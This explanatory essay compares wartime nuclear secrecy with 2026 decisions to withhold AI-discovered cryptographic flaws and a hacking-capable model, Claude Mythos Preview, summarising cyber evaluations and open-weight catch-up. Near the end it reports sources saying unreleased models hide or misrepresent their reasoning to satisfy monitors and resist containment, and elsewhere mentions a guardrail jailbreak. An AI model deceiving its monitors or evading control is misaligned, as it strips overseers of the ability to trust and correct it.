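After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard and Albert Einstein had alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, and a government committee had been set up to coordinate uranium research. Szilard asked the committee to organise secrecy, but the only answer he got, in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young physicists, because giving up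 publication could end their careers.

Acting alone, he held back his own February 1940 paper calculating that a reactor would probably work, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis already in proof. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, but he agreed to delay publication.

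On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had made neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. They had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which strengthened a plan that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun to promote. Breit had joined a committee of the National Research Council, and he wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Under his plan, editors would send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would read them by post, clear the harmless ones and show the others only to selected researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

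Within weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, more than a year before the United States entered the war and without any government role. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but the fall of France had changed his mind. Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium that winter and sent their findings to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war (Inference, 2021).

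### What the silence achieved

Of the results kept secret, the graphite measurements are the most likely to have mattered. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he complied after George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had thought secrecy hopeless a year earlier, took Szilard's side.

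German physicists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Scientific American's *Why the world needs more Leo Szilards* instead attributes the failure to impure graphite. The two explanations are compatible, since impurities could have spoiled the measurement and the American figure would have alerted the Germans to the mistake. But the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle identified the impurity problem in 1941, and the army still considered heavy water the cheaper choice. Keeping the American figure secret therefore probably hindered the German project less than Weart's account implies.

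A halt in publication could also alert a rival. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through American and British journals for responses to his work on fission. He found none, and he noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Stalin's government already had reports from spies in Britain, so Flyorov's letter was only one of several prompts. A more gradual reduction in publishing, or dull papers under the same physicists' names, would have been harder to notice.

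Katja Grace examined the whole campaign in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted. Grace found that Szilard kept many sensitive results out of print and encouraged others to do the same. These efforts probably made a delay to the German project more likely, but they may have made little difference in the end because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

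Wellerstein also rates the early success as modest, but attaches more importance to the institutions that followed. Physicists first censored themselves, then journals screened papers, then the civilian government imposed secrecy, and by 1943 the Army was in control. The people who built these arrangements expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, and some of the scientists involved wanted it to end. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to deduce and publish how the bomb worked, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

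### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates by making them very hard to read or forge without a key. Engineers have long expected large quantum computers to defeat some current methods. NIST, the American standards agency, therefore published the first standards for "post-quantum" replacements in 2024 (Parekh, 2026, *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*).

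In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI later explained that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates these private talks to the summer.

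The first public warning came on 2 December from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's most sensitive networks. The NSA (2026) told those networks' operators to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Other American agencies joined the call and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a statement in which Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and five other companies, including both discoverers, urged organisations to switch "as soon as possible".

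Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, independently supported the finding. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies confirmed their role but did not name any algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were strengthening guardrails to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Withholding the findings went further than restricting a model's release, because even selected customers did not receive them. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

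Five days earlier, by contrast, Anthropic had published AI-assisted results on lattice cryptography, a leading basis for post-quantum encryption. The attack it described would need quantum computing on an astronomical scale to threaten today's systems, so publishing it carried little risk.

### The reported request for a pause

On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported a request for a pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and build on it.

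The companies' statement did not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But the agency could still have asked for a pause in one narrow field without slowing AI in general.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that discoverers should disclose carefully and give defenders time to respond, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser also argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.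 Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

The argument is strong against a long pause but weaker against a short one, because a pause need only delay attackers until defenders have replaced the vulnerable systems. The case for a short pause depends largely on whether rivals are more likely to steal the companies' results or to find the weaknesses themselves. If theft is the main danger, a pause limits what they can take. But it mostly deprives defenders of warning if rivals are already close to finding the weaknesses.

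### How soon others would find the same thing

Secrets of this kind last only until others make the same discovery. In March 1939 groups in Paris and New York found within weeks of each other that fission releases neutrons. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker also reached Turner's withheld idea, suggesting in a secret report in July 1940 that a reactor could produce a new element usable as an explosive. The graphite figure stayed secret longer because it depended on a difficult measurement with very pure material, which competent rivals got wrong.

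A rival can check a mathematical weakness without rare material, which makes it more like Turner's idea than the graphite figure. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. This evidence is limited because the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and they may have used similar methods. VandeHei reports that Google had also told the government, to a lesser extent, of unexpectedly fast progress in the relevant mathematics.

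The formula for many holders of a weapon also applies to many searchers for a secret. If *m* other laboratories search independently and each has a probability *q* of finding the secret in a year, the chance that none has found it after *t* years is (1 − *q*)^(*mt*). The table assumes five such laboratories, and the probabilities are only illustrative.

| Yearly chance for each laboratory | Secret lasts seven months | Secret lasts four years |
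|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 86 percent | 36 percent |
| 20 percent | 52 percent | 1 percent |

Even with the lower figure, a secret would probably last until the middle of 2027 but probably not until the end of 2030, and theft would expose it sooner.

The public warning may also shorten the time before rivals make the same discovery. Flyorov had to infer from the absence of papers on fission that there was something to find, whereas officials in 2026 announced it. They had a good reason, because organisations would not urgently replace their systems without a warning. But rivals now know that the weaknesses exist and that AI models can find them, so a search is less likely to be wasted effort.

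### Whether the delay allows a defence

Physicists in 1940 could not prepare a defence against an atomic bomb, but delay was still valuable because it might let the Allies build the bomb before Germany did. Before the war ended, Szilard himself was arguing that the science could not stay secret. According to CERN Courier, he and James Franck, a colleague in Chicago, warned that many nations, and even non-governmental groups, could make bombs if they had the fissionable material.

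In 2026 a defence already existed, and keeping the discovery secret gave people time to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems to it in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Others will take longer. An executive order of June 2026 gave important federal systems until the end of 2030 to switch how they exchange keys and until the end of 2031 to switch their digital signatures, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Some devices have cryptography built into hardware that their owners cannot easily update and may have to replace.

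New encryption also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. For information that must stay secret for decades, some of the damage may already be irreversible.

### Who decides

In 1939 the scientists who had the results decided whether to publish them. Fermi accepted a majority vote for secrecy in New York, and Joliot-Curie rejected the plan in Paris. Breit's committee was more orderly, but its members were physicists who had appointed themselves with the consent of editors. They at least understood the work and knew most of the people affected, most of whom suffered nothing worse than delayed publication.

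In 2026 two companies and a government made the choice for everyone who relies on the affected systems. VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei approves of how officials handled the cryptography findings, and the NSA has expertise that few other bodies can match. But it also has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from weak foreign encryption when it breaks codes and needs flaws repaired to protect American networks. Its early public warning suggests that it put defence first on this occasion, but outsiders cannot check whether it did so for everything the companies reported.

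## Claude Mythos Preview: a powerful model held back in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to sell it to the public because it was too good at hacking. Unlike the cryptography findings, the model was shared with some outsiders, whom Anthropic chose. Eight months later, we can count how many days passed before the public could download a comparable model.

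### Project Glasswing

Most software contains mistakes. Some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a program, steal data or take over a machine. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then write an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of it. Few people used to have the expertise to do either. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at both. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

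One of the vulnerabilities had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was 16 years old, in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several vulnerabilities to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Developers had fixed all of these by the time Anthropic described them. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew in April without revealing it.

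Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

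Anthropic expected the same abilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful developers, and meant the project to give defenders a head start. The company did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it wanted to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had guardrails that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

Outsiders reportedly got around the restriction on the day of the announcement by reaching the model through a vendor. More than fifty organisations had legitimate access, and each additional organisation or supplier is another possible way in. Unauthorised access of this kind is less serious than theft of the weights, because Anthropic could cut it off.

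### How large the advance was

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model that spring. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

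The second test, The Last Ones, was a "cyber range", a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the range had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

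Two months later, the research organisation Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

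Some people had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI explains that several of their comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and that others used tests on which both models already scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. A much better tool could explain the increase, but Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some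 small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased.

Epoch AI's researchers think the practical gain in this area came mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, both of which save human time. They conclude that the abilities were real and that wide access to them would force defenders to repair software much faster.

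Many security professionals were calmer than governments. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, who accepted that the model was a technical advance but saw no evidence for the alarm about its practical effects. A model can be far ahead at writing exploits and still be of little use to a criminal gang that already breaks in through stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws.

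### Fable 5 and the export-control directive

Anthropic partly lifted the restriction on 9 June, 63 days after it began, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Its guardrails sent certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, instead of letting Fable 5 answer them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced that Anthropic also offered the same model without those guardrails, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of customers who already had Mythos Preview.

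Three days later, on 12 June, the US government issued a directive under export-control law ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers the same day, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

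Anthropic and the US government disagree about the reason for the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details. The company believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the guardrails, that essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

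Anthropic did not claim that its guardrails were perfect. Outside organisations, the US and British governments and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking them before release. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked most of the model's hacking ability, but the company expected that someone eventually would. It therefore relied on making jailbreaks narrow or difficult and on watching for them, which was why it kept customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to require a recall.

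A senior official gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said Anthropic had been unwilling to address the vulnerabilities in Fable 5 and had lost the government's trust through its conduct. Anthropic had a product to defend, and the official spoke anonymously about an unprecedented order. Anthropic's account has the advantage of including specific claims that the government could have contradicted. But a narrow jailbreak can be an early sign of a wider one, which would give officials a reason to worry before any harm occurred.

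The Commerce Department first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick had described the talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

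The episode changed how other companies released their models. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and postponed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite the best one. An executive order signed in June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before trusted partners receive it. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Some European politicians called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

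Anthropic has since turned its own restriction into graded access. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, with fewer requests blocked at the higher tiers. The Glasswing members have moved into a tier called Specialized Access.

### How soon others caught up

Anthropic's lead over its American rivals was short. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by 14 May, 37 days after the announcement, outside tests suggested OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber model was just as good at finding bugs and writing exploits. OpenAI, like Anthropic, could control who used its model. The release date of an equally capable open-weight model matters more for misuse, because its developer could not switch it off.

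AISI measures this lag by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The leading open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on longer simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

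The next candidate was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July and whose weights it planned to publish on 27 July. The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the top American models. One part of the assessment used 41 recent vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Models got credit for each stage they reached, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the overall scores as 32.2 percent for K3 and an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. K3 never reached the final stage, while the best American models reached it for an average of 20 of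 the 41 vulnerabilities.

On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 of the attack's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. K3's score is almost the same as that of Opus 4.6, a model from February, which is consistent with a lag of about five months. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No model before Mythos Preview had completed it.

These figures compare ability, so they understate how useful the open-weight model was to an attacker. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' guardrails for the test, but customers get those models with the guardrails on. K3 attempted whatever the testers asked. Someone without special access to an American model might therefore have got more practical help from K3, even though it was much worse at hacking.

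Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that anyone could download it. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the model was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on the institute's new cyber ranges. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so on this evidence an open-weight model had caught up with the model that Anthropic restricted in April.

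The evidence comes from few attempts. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro took over a small simulated company in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. Neither completed the most difficult range. With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the two models could still differ a good deal. The ranges again had no active defenders, and they do not separately test exploit-writing, where K3 had been weakest in July.

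K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights, but the model still seems to have plenty of hacking skill.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests rate GPT-5.5-Cyber equal to Mythos Preview | by 14 May | 37 |
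| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with guardrails | 9 June | 63 |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, well behind | 27 July | 111 |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 211 |
| AISI reports that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 | 8 December | 245 |

An open-weight model matched Mythos Preview in November, seven months after April and sooner than the earlier figures suggested. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by another four to seven months. Together, those figures put the match 11 to 14 months after April, between March and June 2027. The difference between the expected and actual dates may be smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit-writing, while AISI's comparison used simulated networks. The low end of Epoch AI's interval for the lead, three months,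 plus a four-month lag would also total seven. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an unusually large jump by one company brings it an unusually long lead.

### What the restriction bought

The best date in the table to use for the end of the delay is 4 November. Fable 5, a similar model, was released to the public in June, but with hacking requests blocked, and K3 was not good enough. The restriction therefore added at most 211 days before anyone with enough computers could run a comparable model without guardrails.

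The real benefit was smaller because attackers were not limited to 2025 tools in the meantime. GPT-5.5 was widely available that spring. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Mythos Preview was about four months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, and the restriction kept that advantage from people who could already use GPT-5.5.

Delay is useful only if defenders use it to repair software. Suppose that they repair half of the known vulnerabilities every *h* days. After *t* days the share still open is

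2^(−*t*/*h*)

| Time to repair half | Open after 63 days | Open after 111 days | Open after 211 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23 percent | 8 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 90 days | 62 percent | 43 percent | 20 percent |
| 180 days | 78 percent | 65 percent | 44 percent |

The repair times are illustrative. Organisations that repair software quickly had nearly finished by November and gained little from the extra months after July. Slow ones still had almost half of their vulnerabilities unrepaired. The calculation also overstates the defenders' progress, because it assumes that they found every vulnerability on the first day and that new software brings no new ones.

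The American nuclear monopoly lasted 1,505 days, about seven times as long as the 211 days before K3.1 Pro. How each period ended matters at least as much as how long it lasted. The Soviet bomb raised the number of governments with nuclear weapons from one to two in August 1949, adding one to *n*, the number of holders in the earlier calculation. In November 2026, *n* rose by far more, because the ability to attack networks at this level spread from a few companies and their chosen customers to anyone who could download a file and pay for the computers.

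The two leads also served different purposes. The United States had no defence against a Soviet bomb, so it spent its four years building more bombs of its own. The Glasswing partners could make the new capability less dangerous by repairing the software it could be used to attack. They also had a much better forecast of how long their lead would last. Groves told people to expect a Soviet bomb in twenty years. In July, AISI published an estimate of 4 to 7 months, and the weights of K3.1 Pro came out just under five months after Mythos 5.

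The leading companies have since advanced further. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have beaten the range that both Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro failed. An early leader in AI can stay ahead for years even as each capability spreads within months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open-weight models in 2027.

### Why Anthropic held back

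Historians studying the 1940s can read records of Truman's private conversations, but the only evidence of why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview is public statements and the order of events. That evidence fits some motives better than others.

Fear of misuse best explains why Anthropic held the model back. Anthropic said in April that it would wait for better guardrails. When it released Fable 5, its blocks on the abilities that had worried it were so broad that many users complained. Anthropic would have had little reason to annoy its customers if it had invented the danger.

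In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog I've done some things, a software developer suspected that the model was simply too expensive to offer widely while Anthropic was struggling to keep up with demand. The high price for participants fits this commercial explanation, as does the timing, if Anthropic found more computing capacity or a cheaper way to run the model by June. But cost cannot explain why Fable 5 sent hacking requests to another model. Anthropic also stood to gain from the restriction in other ways, since the claim that a product is too dangerous to sell is striking publicity for it, and the chosen partners included some of the largest technology companies in the world.

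Government pressure explains the events of June much better than those of April. When Anthropic announced the model, it mentioned ongoing discussions with American officials but presented the restriction as its own decision. By early May, the White House was considering rules on releasing new models. From 12 June, the government made the decisions, and Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong.

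Anthropic most likely restricted the model because it feared misuse, and kept the restriction short because it wanted to sell the model. Sixty-three days is a short time to develop and test guardrails for a model that could break into every major operating system.

### Release decisions and the president's authority to launch

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the president of the United States, who alone can order an American nuclear launch. Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic cannot kill huge numbers of people in half an hour, but each makes decisions about releasing models that could eventually harm millions. People object to the concentration of power in both cases. Members of Congress have proposed limiting a president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans are uncomfortable with the present rule, according to polls, and some other nuclear-armed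 countries require more than one person to agree.

The nuclear comparison is right that only a few people decide. Anthropic chose which fifty-odd organisations could use Mythos Preview to defend themselves, and hospitals, small firms and most foreign governments had no say. But one difference is in Anthropic's favour, which is that its decisions can be overruled and reversed. In June, the Commerce Department overruled the company three days after the release of Fable 5, and the company withdrew the model within hours. No one has the legal power to overrule a president's launch order, and a missile can't be called back.

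Refusing to release a model also achieves less than refusing to launch nuclear weapons. If a president decides against a launch, the American arsenal stays unused. Amodei could keep Mythos Preview from the public but had no influence over Moonshot, which published the weights of a comparable model seven months later. A company head has nearly sole authority to release a model but much less power to stop others from releasing the same capability. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A single company's restraint can provide some of that time, but gaining more would require its competitors, including those in China, to hold back as well.

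### Models that staff think unsafe to release

By November, the same question had come up about more powerful models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies, who say many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

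Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it, but newer models raise a different worry. The sources told Mills that these models are hard to contain or control even in internal tests, and that some hide or misrepresent their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Keeping such a model inside the company stops customers from misusing it, but does little about what the model itself might do there. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. A warhead in a guarded bunker does not pose this problem, because it does not act by itself.

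The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not deny the difficulty. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

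Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit first. Anthropic now has shareholders on the stock exchange, and a restriction longer than the one in April would cost it more. Under one idea being discussed, companies would keep their best models internal and sell products made with their help, for instance in science and mathematics. That would ease the conflict between safety and revenue, but only a handful of companies could then use the most capable AI in the world, and outsiders would be less able to test what it can do.

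## The Nth Country Experiment: designing a bomb without secrets

A company can keep a dangerous capability to itself only until somebody else builds it. The American government had the same worry about the atomic bomb. After France became the fourth country to test one in 1960, analysts began talking about the "Nth country", since any number might follow. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. A year later the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began a secret experiment to find out whether a country could design a bomb without access to classified information.

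### Three physicists and a library

The National Security Archive (2025), a private research institute in Washington, has published the main records. Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates in physics and knew little about nuclear weapons. They were appointed for one year, but the project lasted three. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The design took about three person-years of work.

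The participants had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small nation could build in small numbers to gain influence abroad. They could use the open literature and unclassified help, including computer time, but no classified information. They still held security clearances, because American law treats a bomb design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if it draws only on public sources.

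The oversight committee communicated with the team only in writing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that a raised eyebrow could have given something away. When the team wanted to run a test, it wrote a description of the test. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), an intermediary passed the description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back.

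The three had some advantages over the Manhattan Project's scientists. They knew that a bomb could work, and they could draw on twenty years of publications about explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Some of this material came from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

Dobson and Selden had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, which they put through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They could have finished earlier, but they had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb dropped on Japan, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than scientific appeal. Dobson and Selden then toured the CIA, the State Department and other agencies, presenting their work in the style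 of a television news programme.

### Whether the design would have worked

According to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), the Energy Department released part of the experiment's summary report in 1995 at the Archive's request. Government reviewers had blacked out the main conclusions, most of the design and the list of what the team had read.

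In the surviving text, the physicists call their design "credible without a test". They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, without testing. A State Department notice described the result as a "workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's.

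Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is not convinced, and suspects that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most. In the released parts of their critique, Eby and Germain call confidence in the expected yield unwarranted, and their more detailed calculations disagree with two of the team's figures. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had calibrated their equations against many test explosions, which the team could not do.

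Documents released since then weaken this case a little. They show that Frank told officials at the time that the experiment was a success, which is better evidence than a remark remembered decades later. But "success" may mean only that the team produced a design worth reviewing, and the State Department notice took its information about the result from a briefing on the experiment. The records show that professionals took the design seriously, but not how large the explosion would have been.

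When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have designed the bomb, Frank suggested not, and said these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also got reliable test results from experienced weapons designers, whereas a real Nth country would have had to run and interpret its own experiments.

Most importantly, they had only a paper design. An appendix to the report estimated that a reactor and processing plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. A staff of 300 would put in three person-years of work, as much as the whole design took, in less than four days. Someone would then have had to shape the plutonium and assemble the weapon without being killed.

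### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland, an anti-nuclear activist and former air force pilot, had no access to classified documents. He had worked out his explanation from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy mainly kept the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

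The Department of Energy argued that the article was secret by law even though its contents came from public sources. On 28 March Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction against publication, a step American courts very rarely take. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping publication would limit the magazine's freedom for a time, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

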